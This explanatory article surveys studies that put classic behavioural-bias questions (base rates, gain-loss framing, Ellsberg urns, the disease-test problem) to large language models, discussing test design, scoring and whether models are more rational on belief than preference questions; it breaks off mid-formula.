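# Behavioural-bias tests on large language models: where they outperform people and where they repeat human errors

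## What a behavioural-bias test measures and how a language model takes one

A behavioural-bias test is a question, or a pair of questions, designed to reveal systematic departures from a standard of rational judgement or choice. Psychologists and economists wrote the best-known tests to study people, mostly between the 1960s and 1980s. Researchers now put the same questions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

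In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models a set of sixteen questions, one of which is about a coin. You toss a fair coin 150 times and the last toss comes up heads. What is the probability that the next one comes up tails? The rational answer, meaning the answer that the test's chosen standard prescribes, is 0.5, because earlier tosses have no effect on later ones. The human-like answer, meaning the one most human participants gave where that departs from the rational answer, is higher. It reflects the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a streak an independent chance event is more likely to go the other way. Testers count an answer of 0.3 separately, because it is wrong but doesn't match the human error.

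### Two standards of rationality

Bini and colleagues take their standards from economics, which has one for beliefs and one for preferences. The standard for beliefs is Bayes' rule, which fixes how far a piece of evidence E should move the probability of a hypothesis H:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

P(H) is the base rate, or how common something is before considering the evidence about a particular case. P(E | H) is how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(E) is how likely the evidence is overall.

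A question that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1973 illustrates the rule. Jack is 45, careful and conservative, and likes carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. His description was drawn at random from a set of 100. In one version of the question, the set describes 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and in the other the numbers are reversed. Participants estimate the probability that Jack is an engineer. They aren't told how much better the description fits engineers than lawyers, but the rule still constrains the pair of answers. However well it fits, the odds that Jack is an engineer should be 5.4 times as high in the first version as in the second (7/3 divided by 3/7). For example, if the description is twice as likely for an engineer as for a lawyer, the answers should be about 82% and 46%. Someone who gives much the same answer to both versions has neglected the base rate.

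For preferences the standard is expected utility. A rational chooser takes the option with the highest value of

EU = p₁u(w₁) + p₂u(w₂) + …

where each w is the total wealth the chooser could end up with, p is its probability, and u(w) is how much the chooser values it. The formula leaves u open, so it does not settle whether to gamble. What it demands is consistency. In a pair of questions from 1979, Kahneman and Tversky first gave participants an imaginary $1,000 and offered either $500 more for certain or a 50% chance of $1,000 more. Then they gave an imaginary $2,000 and offered either a certain loss of $500 or a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both cases the safe option leaves $1,500, and the gamble leaves $1,000 or $2,000 with equal chances. Most people played safe in the first case and gambled in the second, which no single u can justify.

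A test can define "rational" more narrowly than expected utility theory requires. Bini and colleagues count only choosing the safe option in both cases as rational. They classify gambling both times as "other", although someone who likes risk could do that without violating expected utility theory.

### Two distinctions

The first distinction is between belief questions and preference questions. A belief question is about what is true or how likely something is, and the tester judges the answer against logic or probability theory. A preference question is about which option to take, and the tester checks whether the choices are consistent with expected utility theory.

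Questions also differ in the information they give. Some have stated odds, meaning that the text gives the probabilities or enough information to calculate them. Others involve qualitative uncertainty, meaning that the probabilities are neither given nor calculable, and the answerer has to judge them from verbal descriptions or incomplete evidence. "Qualitative uncertainty" is a description, not an established term in this research. Bini and colleagues, for instance, sort their questions only by belief and preference.

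| | Stated odds | Qualitative uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Belief question** | A fair coin has just landed heads. What is the probability of tails on the next toss? | A colleague writes that a deal will "probably" go through. What probability does the colleague have in mind? |
| **Preference question** | Would you rather have $500 for certain or a 50% chance of $1,000? | One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 balls, red and black in unknown proportion. From which would you draw, to win $20 if the ball is red? |

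Whether a question tests beliefs or preferences is separate from whether it states the odds. The $500 question, for example, gives exact odds but tests preferences. The two distinctions are easy to confuse because the textbook belief question comes with numbers and everyday preferences mostly do not. A model that does well on the coin question and badly on the urn question might have trouble with preferences or with missing odds, and those two questions alone cannot show which.

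Correct answers also get harder to define towards the right of the table. Belém, Kelly and colleagues, in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, studied how models turn words such as "probably" into numbers. The models' answers can be judged only against people's rough agreement about what such words mean, because no calculation gives the correct number.

The urn question, which Daniel Ellsberg devised in 1961, needs a second half: from which urn would you draw to win $20 if the ball is black? People tend to pick the known urn both times, a pattern called ambiguity aversion. Someone who strictly prefers the known urn for red must think that red has less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn, and the same reasoning applies to black. The two chances would add up to less than 100%, which is impossible. However, a chooser who rates the unknown urn at exactly 50:50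 is indifferent, and may pick the known urn twice without being inconsistent. The prompt that Bini and colleagues used has no "no preference" option, so such a chooser would look biased.

Some questions belong partly in each column. The question about Jack gives the base rate as a number but doesn't give the weight of his description. In another of Kahneman and Tversky's questions, Linda is a former philosophy student who cared deeply about social justice, and participants choose whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be both a bank teller and an active feminist. Nobody can calculate either probability, but the first must be at least as high as the second because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Choosing the second option is the conjunction fallacy.

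### What is taking the test

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It first learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, mostly written by people, in a stage called pretraining. Developers then shape its answers by fine-tuning it with example answers, human ratings or rewards that a program can check. Fine-tuning with human ratings is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reasoning model is trained further to write out intermediate steps before it answers, and users can often set how many tokens it may use for them. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues think human biases probably enter models through both the text and the training procedure.

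### Running the test

First the tester adapts the question. Bini and colleagues made small changes to the original questions. In one about driving to another shop to save $5, they cut the drive from 20 minutes to 5 to allow for inflation since 1981. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2025) advises against reusing well-known items word for word, because the items and their answers may be in the model's training text. Malberg and colleagues avoided this problem by writing templates with gaps. GPT-4o filled the gaps using 200 management scenarios, producing 30,000 tests.

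The answer format has to let a program read thousands of replies. Bini and colleagues required four fields: a choice, a confidence level between 0 and 1, an explanation of under 50 words, and a label saying whether the reasoning was intuitive or analytical. Because the choice came first, a model that had not reasoned beforehand gave its answer before writing any explanation. Malberg and colleagues let the model reason freely, then used a second prompt to extract the option it had chosen. This difference alone may lead to different results.

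A test's format can also distort the model's answers. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) describes tests on moral dilemmas in which many of a model's preferences reversed when the experimenters relabelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". Because models favour certain positions in a list, Malberg and colleagues reversed the order of the options in a random half of their tests.

The tester then sends the question many times through an API, which lets one program query another. Each call starts a new conversation with no memory of earlier ones. Bini and colleagues made 100 calls per question to each model and treated each call as one participant. Where the original study had the same person answer two questions, they put both in one call and instructed the model to treat them separately. The model still produces its second answer from text that includes the first, so the first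 can influence the second. Malberg and colleagues avoided this by using separate calls.

A model's answers vary between calls because it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one. A setting called temperature adjusts those probabilities, and lower values favour the likelier tokens more strongly. If a model choosing between two letters gives A 60% and B 40% at temperature 1, A comes up about 69% of the time at 0.5, the value Bini and colleagues chose. At 0, A comes up every time, so the data no longer show that the choice was close. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) used only temperature 0 and lists this among its limitations. Even temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical replies. In *BAIT* (2026), which tests whether models can find manipulative passages in news articles, the outputs of six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, still varied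 across repeated queries. Lin attributes such variation to rounding in the hardware's arithmetic, changes in the provider's infrastructure and unannounced updates to the model.

Finally, the tester sorts the answers into rational, human-like and other. Bini and colleagues counted an answer as human-like if it matched the most common answer in the earlier psychology studies; they did not recruit people for the comparison. The "other" group is informative when the question format allows such answers. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, read the models' reasoning as well as their final answers, and found that most wrong answers from seven models of the time were not human-like. GPT-3.5 had the highest rate of human-like errors, at 21.7% of its answers, but another 44% of its answers were wrong in some other way. Bini and colleagues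 found few "other" answers, and the format must be part of the reason. When the Linda question offers only two statements, every wrong choice counts as human-like, even one made at random.

### The paired design

Many decisions, such as what share of a budget a marketing manager should spend on promoting a new phone package, have no correct answer to check against. For these, testers write a control question and an altered version that differs only in a feature that should not matter, then measure how far the answer shifts.

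In one pair of prompts from Malberg and colleagues, the model plays a marketing manager and chooses what share to allocate, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The altered version first adds a question about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. This tests for anchoring, in which an irrelevant number mentioned beforehand pulls an estimate towards it.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, took 30 of these pairs, ran each version ten times per model and setting at temperature 1, and scored the shift as

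s = k × (mean altered answer − mean control answer) ÷ (n − 1)

where n is the number of options and k is +1 or −1, set so that a positive score means a shift in the direction seen in people. If the average choice moves from option 5 to option 8 out of 11, in the human direction, the score is 0.3. A score of zero means that the feature made no difference to the average answer. A negative score is also a bias by this definition, since the model is still responding to something irrelevant, only not as people do.

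Malberg and colleagues divide by the larger of the two answers instead. On a seven-point scale, their formula gives 0.67 for a move from option 1 to option 3 and 0.29 for a move from 5 to 7. Kraishan's formula gives 0.33 for both, so scores from the two papers are not comparable, even on identical questions.

The design works only if the altered feature is irrelevant to the answer. Lin's review describes an experiment in which George Gui and Olivier Toubia raised a product's price from $5 to $8 and asked a model whether a customer would buy. The model answered as if competitors' prices and the rest of the market had changed too. Similarly, a manager who hears "more than 87%?" might reasonably take the number as a hint about what is normal. In Jack's question, by contrast, the altered feature is the base rate, which does matter, so the bias shows up as a failure to adjust the answer when the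 base rate changes.

### Why 100 calls are not 100 people

A hundred people each bring a different history to a question, but a hundred calls to a language model all sample one model with the same training and internal settings. According to Lin's workflow, analysing those responses as if they came from independent participants is pseudoreplication, which makes the sample look large and the margins of error far too narrow.

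The results of Bini and colleagues show that asking a model the same question repeatedly can add little information. Their four main models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, all since replaced) each answered sixteen questions. In 53 of the 64 combinations of model and question, the share of rational answers was exactly 0% or exactly 100%. A statistical test on 100 identical replies gives a tiny p-value, but this shows only that the same model would probably give the same reply to the same wording again. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) tried to repeat 14 psychology studies with GPT-3.5 but could not analyse six of them because the model gave almost the same answer every time.

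A language model can match people's average answers and still respond differently when conditions or wording change. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites large replications in which GPT-4 reproduced 73–81% of the main effects in published psychology experiments, but 46–63% of the interactions, where one factor changes the size of another's effect. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found that models' answers diverged from people's when small changes in wording greatly altered a question's meaning. They recommend checking models against human data for every new use.

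Repeated calls are useful for measuring how one version of one model answers one wording of a question, and how consistently. To support a broader claim, a tester needs more questions, wordings and models. Kraishan made 12,350 calls but treated the 30 question pairs as the independent observations, which left five for each of the six biases tested.

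## Belief questions and preference questions compared

In 2024, Bini and colleagues asked twelve models ten questions about beliefs and six about preferences. The models came out between 2022 and 2024, three each from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, and none is a reasoning model. The large models gave mostly rational answers to the belief questions and human-like answers to at least half of the preference questions.

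### What the large models answered

The table gives the results for the six preference questions. Each cell shows the percentage of rational answers, followed by the percentage of human-like ones. Any remaining answers were neither.

| Question | Usual human answer | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given $1,000, then $500 for certain or a 50% chance of $1,000; given $2,000, then the same amounts as losses | Play safe with the gain, gamble with the loss | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 |
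| A 50:50 bet to win $110 or lose $100 | Turn it down | 100 / 0 | 34 / 66 | 12 / 88 | 100 / 0 |
| $5 for certain or a 0.1% chance of $5,000; then the same amounts as losses | Gamble on the win, accept the certain loss | 92 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 28 / 0 |
| A five-minute drive to save $5 on a $15 calculator; then on a $125 one | Drive only for the cheap calculator | 19 / 81 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
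| $100 today or $110 tomorrow; then $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 | Take the earlier money only if it comes today | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 7 / 93 |
| The urns with known and unknown odds | Pick the known urn both times | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly human-like answers on five of the six questions, Claude 3 Opus on four, and GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B on three each. The third row is an exception to the general pattern. People tend to like a tiny chance of a big win and pay to avoid a tiny chance of a big loss, but none of the four models ever gave that pair of answers.

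Gemini 1.5 Pro was mostly rational on all ten belief questions, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on eight, and Llama 3 70B on five. Three of the questions test whether the answerer allows for sample size. In one, the answerer must say whether a large hospital with about 45 births a day or a small one with about 15 has more days on which over 60% of the babies are boys. The small hospital does, on about 15% of its days compared with about 7% of the large hospital's, because small samples stray further from the average. The other seven questions cover base rates, the Linda problem, a coin toss, testing a rule by turning over cards, anchoring and two kinds of overconfidence.

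GPT-4 came close on a ninth, an overconfidence question asking for ranges that are 90% likely to contain each of twenty facts. Of its 100 answers, 51 were rational, too few to be reliably more than half. Its one outright failure was another sample-size question, where the aim is to guess which of two colours is in the majority. You may draw nine beads from an urn of 10 or fifteen from an urn of 100, putting each bead back before the next draw. Both urns have the same mix of colours, so fifteen draws are better, but GPT-4 chose the small urn all 100 times, even though it answered the hospital question correctly every time.

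### The gain-and-loss pair

The first row of the table is the Kahneman and Tversky pair in which both questions lead to the same final amounts. Let w be what the chooser owned beforehand. Playing safe with the gain means that

u(w + 1,500) > ½u(w + 1,000) + ½u(w + 2,000)

Gambling with the loss means that

½u(w + 1,000) + ½u(w + 2,000) > u(w + 1,500)

The two inequalities contradict each other for every u and w. Only someone who values the two options equally could choose differently in the two questions without being inconsistent.

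This proof depends on the opening payments. Without them, the two questions would have different final outcomes, so someone could avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses without violating expected utility. The function u could curve one way above the person's current wealth and the other way below it. Kahneman and Tversky ruled this out by paying $1,000 more at the start of the loss version, which makes the final amounts identical.

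Prospect theory explains the usual human answers by assuming that people value changes from a starting point rather than total wealth, and that each further dollar of change matters less. The calculation therefore leaves out the opening payment. Suppose, ignoring the theory's adjustment of probabilities, that the value of a gain is its square root and the value of a loss is minus the square root of its size. A certain gain of $500 is then worth 22.4 and a 50% chance of gaining $1,000 is worth 15.8, so the safe option has the higher value. A certain loss of $500 is worth −22.4 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000 is worth −15.8, so the gamble has the higher value.

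GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the same pair of answers that people tend to give in all 100 calls. Each model still had its first answer in its context when it gave the contradictory second one, but the instruction to treat the two questions separately may have discouraged it from comparing them.

### Opposite trends

Each model family in the experiment has an older model, a smaller recent one and a large recent one. On preference questions, answers became more human-like from Claude 2, which gave mostly human-like answers to one question, to the smaller Claude 3 Haiku with three and Claude 3 Opus with four. On belief questions, answers became more rational. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two questions, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash to five and Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten.

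Bini and colleagues estimated these differences across all four families:

| Change in the share of answers, in percentage points | Preference: rational | Preference: human-like | Belief: rational | Belief: human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large recent models compared with older ones | −23 | +27 | +41 | −33 |
| Large recent models compared with smaller recent ones | −33 | +22 (not statistically significant) | +24 | −16 |

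The model families also differ. Across all three models in each family, Gemini gave rational answers to preference questions 23 percentage points less often than GPT, and human-like answers 17 points more often. Llama's weakness was belief questions, where it gave rational answers 25 points less often than GPT and human-like answers 21 points more often. Claude did not differ reliably from GPT on either kind of question.

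The trend in beliefs is fairly solid for these models, but there is less evidence for the trend in preferences than the thousands of answers suggest. Because a model tends to repeat its answers, the comparison by generation is effectively based on four pairs of models on six questions, or 24 comparisons. If six or seven of these switched to human-like answers, the result would be a rise of 27 points. A different choice of six questions could have changed the result substantially.

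Another problem with the comparison by size is that Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, although OpenAI has not published the size of either. GPT-4o is also newer and scores slightly higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (88.7 against 86.5), so the model they treat as larger is not the more capable one.

A trend across two generations of models is not a safe guide to the models of late 2026, many of which reason at length before they answer. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback moved preferences in one direction while more data and computing power moved beliefs in the other, but they did not test either idea.

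### Investing from stock charts

Most of these questions are short puzzles. To get closer to a real financial decision, Bini and colleagues repeated a 2022 experiment by Bose and colleagues. Participants in the original saw a chart of one stock's price over a year and decided how to split 1,000 units of money between that stock and a safe bank account for the next twelve months. Bose and colleagues used an algorithm to estimate which parts of each chart would catch the eye, then used those estimates to calculate a weighted average of the stock's daily returns. This average, which they called visual salience, helped to predict how much people invested, even after the researchers allowed for other explanations.

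Six of the twelve models could read images. Bini and colleagues showed each of these models 1,000 charts, repeating every chart four times. In all three families, the larger model's investments rose more with visual salience than the smaller model's, although the difference was not statistically significant for GPT. Bini and colleagues conclude that the larger models are more human-like on this test too.

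Of the three larger models, only Claude 3 Opus invested more when the eye-catching returns were good, as people do. In the smaller models, the effect of salience was negative or close to zero, with coefficients of −0.0105 for GPT-4o, −0.0002 for Claude 3 Haiku and −0.0301 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Adding the estimated differences between the larger and smaller models gives −0.0016 for GPT-4, +0.0171 for Claude 3 Opus and −0.0076 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro still went against the human pattern, but less than their smaller versions did.

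Whether this is a preference question is also debatable. Bose and colleagues interpret the effect of salience as a preference, but how much you invest in a stock depends partly on what you expect its price to do. The chart gives no odds, so a model's larger investment after a striking rise may reflect a preference for the stock's history or an expectation that the rise will continue.

### Eighteen biases in three wordings

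Chen, Kirshner and colleagues (2025), in *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 18 human biases and reached a similar conclusion. They used the June 2023 versions and ran each condition 30 times at temperature 1. They gave each test in its standard wording from psychology, in a version about managing inventory and in a version about other business operations. For example, a choice between two lotteries became a choice between two order quantities whose profits depend on demand. Kirshner, in *Managers versus ChatGPT*, puts the total at nearly 8,000 responses.

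The models mirrored human biases in almost half of the experiments. INFORMS, which publishes the journal, rounded this up to "half the tests" in the headline of its press release, *AI Thinks Like Us* (2025). The models' answers in the other experiments were not all correct. In one test, the model has won $15 and must name the amount that would make it worth waiting three months, a year or three years. GPT-3.5 misapplied the formula for interest and often gave an amount below $15, which is neither rational nor human-like.

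GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on problems with a definite mathematical solution, and more biased on preference problems. One of the mathematical problems is to count the ways a bus can stop at exactly two, five or eight of ten stations. The answers are 45, 252 and 45, but people's estimates fall as the number of stops rises. Both models were usually right, but the odds of a mistake were about 87% lower for GPT-4.

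A raffle question shows the opposite change. A ticket costs $2 and gives a 2.08% chance of a $70 prize, so it is worth about $1.46 on average. When Chen and colleagues asked whether to buy a ticket, GPT-4 almost always advised against it. When they said the user already had a ticket and a friend was offering $2 for it, GPT-4 advised keeping it every time. This is the endowment effect, in which people value a thing more once they own it. GPT-3.5 did not show it in the standard wording.

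GPT-4 could even be more susceptible than people. In another test, a student on the way to a quiz wonders whether the car is locked. GPT-4 went straight to class every time when the prompt emphasised how upsetting it would be to miss the start of the quiz for nothing, but only 3% of the time when it emphasised a burgled car. Students in the original experiment did so about 66% and 31% of the time. GPT-3.5 went back to the car almost regardless of the prompt.

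Chen and colleagues found the answers fairly consistent across the three wordings, with clear exceptions. In the inventory version of the regret test, GPT-4 tended to place a rush order whichever regret the prompt mentioned. Given a choice between a certain $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000, it preferred the certain money in the standard and inventory wordings but the gamble in the operations wording.

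GPT-4's answer to the loss version of that last question seems to conflict with the findings of Bini and colleagues. It accepted a certain loss of $3,000 rather than an 80% chance of losing $4,000, whereas in the gain-and-loss pair it always gambled to avoid a loss. But the certain loss of $3,000 is smaller than the gamble's average loss of $3,200, while the two losses in the gain-and-loss pair are equal on average. GPT-4 may have gambled only when the gamble's average loss was no larger than the certain loss.

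### A broader benchmark

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, ran a much wider range of tests, from personality questionnaires to games between copies of the same model. They compared models such as GPT-4o, DeepSeek v2.5, Qwen and Llama 2 with published human scores. The models scored well overall, and larger ones scored better.

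The benchmark separates theoretical rationality, which concerns beliefs, from practical rationality, which concerns decisions. This division resembles the one between belief and preference questions but does not match it, because Zhou and colleagues count base-rate neglect, the conjunction fallacy and the gambler's fallacy as practical. A model that is good at probability therefore gains points for practical rationality, so their results cannot confirm or refute the opposite trends. They also found that people did better than the models at inductive, deductive and causal reasoning, which does not fit the simple view that models are good at beliefs and bad at decisions.

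Most models scored below people in game theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. When the game is played once, Zhou and colleagues count betrayal as rational because it is the best reply to anything the other player does. Most models scored above people in a separate set of games that rewards players for achieving good results together. A model that cooperates with everyone would lose points in the first set and gain them in the second. On the questionnaires, every model tested described itself as a more rational decision-maker than people described themselves, but self-descriptions are weak evidence of behaviour.

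### Is preference the right dividing line?

One rival explanation is that models go wrong when a question leaves out the odds, and that preference questions happen to leave them out more often. The six preference questions count against this. Three are lotteries with stated odds, two (the calculator and the delayed payment) involve no chance at all, and only the urn question hides the odds. With four models and six questions there are 24 combinations, and human-like answers were in the majority in 15:

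| Type of preference question | Combinations with mostly human-like answers |
|---|---|
| Lotteries with stated odds | 5 of 12 |
| No chance involved | 6 of 8 |
| Unknown odds | 4 of 4 |

Missing odds can explain at most four of the fifteen. The raffle is further evidence that they are not the full explanation, because GPT-4 had the prize and the probability and still gave inconsistent advice.

Three of the belief questions do not state the odds. One asks for the share of African countries in the United Nations after giving the model a random number, one asks for ranges around twenty facts, and one asks the model to estimate its own score on a finance quiz. Among the large models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were reliably rational in seven of the nine combinations of model and question. Llama 3 70B gave the human-like answer to all three questions every time.

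Kirshner proposes another distinction, between questions with a recognisable formula, which GPT applies, and questions without one, where GPT falls back on something like human intuition. Chen and colleagues drew a similar contrast in a version of their study dated May 2024, between problems that are explicitly mathematical and ones that are "complicated, ambiguous, and implicit". This explains why GPT-4 did well on questions about delayed payments in both studies. When asked how much it would want in return for waiting, it applied a constant interest rate, as consistency requires. The distinction also fits two failures on questions about chance. GPT-4 usually broke the rules of probability when ranking eight statements about Linda, and its imitation coin tosses alternated too often, more so than GPT-3.5's. But the distinction doesn't explain why GPT-4 kept the ticket in the raffle question,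 which has a very simple formula.

The layout of the questions may matter too. Five of the six preference questions have two parts, and the error is a mismatch between the two answers. Only two of the ten belief questions, those about Jack and the United Nations, have this layout, and they are the two on which Claude 3 Opus failed to give mostly rational answers. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to both, so layout cannot be the whole explanation. A tester would need more two-part belief questions and more one-part preference questions to separate the effect of layout from that of question type.

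The split between beliefs and preferences is a fair summary of these models' results. It is less convincing as an explanation, because preference questions also tend to lack a formula and to involve errors that span two answers rather than one.

### Is a human-like preference an error?

All of this assumes expected utility is the right standard. The case for it is strongest when two questions describe the same outcomes in different words. Suppose you hold the gamble from the gain-and-loss pair. I describe it as a possible gain, and you pay me $1 to swap it for the safe option. Then I describe it as a possible loss, and you pay me $1 to swap back. You end up with the same gamble and $2 less.

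In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman gave an example in which the usual preferences directly cost money. Participants made two choices together. The first was between a certain gain of $240 and a 25% chance of $1,000, and the second between a certain loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most took the certain gain and the risky loss. Together, these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better in every case.

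The case is weaker for the bet to win $110 or lose $100. Turning it down is compatible with expected utility if the chooser is poor enough. Suppose u is the logarithm of wealth, a common textbook choice. The chooser should then accept only if

(w + 110)(w − 100) > w²

which simplifies to w > 1,100. Someone with $1,000 to their name is right to refuse. The prompt doesn't say how much the model owns, so a single refusal cannot be inconsistent with anything. There is a good reply to this, however. Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that a risk-averse person who would refuse this bet at every level of wealth must also refuse a 50:50 bet to lose $1,000 or win any amount at all, even a billion dollars. Expected utility can excuse one refusal, but it is a poor explanation of why so many people with savings refuse.

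The question about $100 today or $110 tomorrow needs a different standard, because expected utility does not cover how delay affects value. The standard usually used assumes that each day of delay multiplies the utility of a payment by the same factor d, which is less than 1. Taking the $100 today then means that u(100) > d × u(110). Multiplying both sides by d³⁰ gives the same comparison for payments in 30 and 31 days, so someone who takes the $100 today should also take $100 in 30 days over $110 in 31. But someone might sensibly take the $100 today and still wait the extra day a month from now, because money in hand is safe and any promise could be broken.

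Some philosophers and economists reject part of expected utility theory. Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample in 1953. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No utility function u fits both choices, because the first requires 0.11u(1 million) > 0.10u(5 million) + 0.01u(0) and the second requires the reverse. Many people still stand by both choices after seeing the proof. Lara Buchak, in the 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, argues that they may be right to, because a rational person can care about how bad the worst outcome is as well as the average.

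Buchak's theory would not justify the gain-and-loss answers, though, because both versions have the same outcomes, including the worst one, with the same probabilities. To defend those answers, you would have to say that losing $500 feels worse than never having had it, and that the feeling is part of the outcome. That is a reasonable defence of a person's answers, but it is much harder to make for a language model, especially when the $2,000 it starts with is hypothetical.

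The two main studies apply different standards. Bini and colleagues allow for caution, which expected utility permits. Chen and colleagues go by average winnings, so they count it as a departure from rationality when GPT-4 takes a certain $3,000 over a gamble worth $3,200 on average. Some of the "bias" in their results is therefore ordinary caution.

It is also unclear whose preferences the model is giving. The gain-and-loss prompt begins "In addition to whatever you own", but a language model owns nothing. It might answer as an adviser, as an imitation of a typical person or as an agent spending someone else's money. If the task is to predict what most people would choose, a human-like answer is accurate. For an adviser, the right choice depends on how much risk the client wants to take, and an adviser whose recommendation changes when the same outcomes are reworded cannot be following the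 client's wishes.

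## Problems with stated numbers

The best-known belief question with stated odds is about a medical test. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000. A test detects every case but also comes back positive for 5% of people without the disease. Someone tests positive, and you know nothing else about them. What is the probability that they have the disease?

### The disease test

Bayes' rule gives the answer directly:

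P(disease | positive) = (0.001 × 1) ÷ (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) = 0.001 ÷ 0.05095 ≈ 0.0196

The chance that someone who tests positive has the disease is the share of all people who have the disease and test positive, divided by the share of all people who test positive, with or without the disease. This comes to about 2%.

You can reach the same answer by counting. Of 100,000 people, 100 have the disease, and all of them test positive. Of the other 99,900, 5% also test positive, which is 4,995 people. So 100 of the 5,095 people who test positive, or 1.96%, have the disease. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage showed in 1995 that people reason better about such problems when they get counts instead of percentages. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* uses the example of a mammogram that detects 90% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy women. If 1% of women have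 breast cancer, only about 9% of those who test positive have it.

In 1978, Casscells and colleagues put the disease question to 60 doctors and students at Harvard Medical School. Their average answer was 56%. Manrai and colleagues repeated the study in 2014. *Can artificial intelligence improve medicine's uncomfortable relationship with Maths?* (Valetopoulou, Williams and Marcus, 2024) repeated it at a British hospital.

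| Study | People asked | Answered about 2% | Answered 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casscells and colleagues, 1978 | 60 | 11 (18%) | 27 (45%) |
| Manrai and colleagues, 2014 | 61 | 14 (23%) | 27 (44%) |
| Valetopoulou and colleagues, 2024 | 60 | 10 (17%) | 34 (57%) |

Seniority made little difference in the 2014 study. According to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*, 6 of 25 attending physicians and 2 of 10 medical students answered correctly.

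People who answer 95% have probably subtracted the false-positive rate from 100%. That gives the probability that a healthy person tests negative, which is the answer to a different question. A related mistake is confusing the probability of a positive result given the disease with the probability of the disease given a positive result. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* illustrates this with a prostate cancer test that is positive for about 86% of men who have the cancer. People who make this mistake conclude that a man with a positive result almost certainly has the cancer.

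Chen and colleagues gave the 1978 wording to the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 30 times each. GPT-4 was right every time. GPT-3.5's odds of being right were about 27 times those of the Harvard group, which implies roughly 26 correct answers out of 30. When the question was about a machine that detects faulty widgets, GPT-4 was again right all 30 times, but GPT-3.5 was less accurate than on the original wording.

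Valetopoulou and colleagues also showed their 60 participants a correct, worked answer from ChatGPT-3.5. Of the 36 who changed their answers, 30 (83%) ended up right. The researchers compare this 83% with the 17% of participants who were right at first, but the 83% excludes everyone who didn't change their answer. At most 40 of the 60 (67%) can have been right at the end. The researchers also point out that the participants may have trusted the model without understanding the calculation any better.

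### Why the problem suits a language model

The question states the prevalence and the false-positive rate, so the model doesn't have to estimate either. The 1978 wording leaves out the share of real cases that the test detects, but this hardly matters. If the test detected only half of them, the answer would be about 1% instead of 2%.

The wording also indicates which method to use, because textbooks combine "prevalence" and "false positive rate" in one standard formula. In a typical answer that Chen and colleagues collected from the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, the model named the quantity it needed, wrote out the formula, noted that the detection rate was missing and substituted the numbers. Once the model has written the formula, it can use it to produce the next step, and only simple arithmetic remains.

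Finally, the answer is a single number that anyone can check, so developers can automatically reward a model for getting such problems right. None of these studies measured how much that kind of training contributed.

The mistakes in those early conversations fit this account. ChatGPT was right in seven out of ten. In two of the other three, it put the correct numbers into the correct formula but got the arithmetic wrong, arriving at 16.67% in one published example. Unlike a person who answers 95%, ChatGPT had used the base rate, and a calculator would have fixed both answers. The errors could not be spotted from its stated confidence, which averaged 99.88% on this problem.

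The Linda problem offers none of these advantages, since the description gives no probabilities to put into a formula.

### Sample size

Some questions with stated numbers depend more on choosing the right principle than on calculating. The hospital question from Bini and colleagues' experiment is one of these. It tests for sample-size neglect, or overlooking how much further small samples stray from the average. When boys and girls are equally likely, the standard deviation of the share of boys, a measure of how far it typically strays from 50%, is

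√(0.25 ÷ n)

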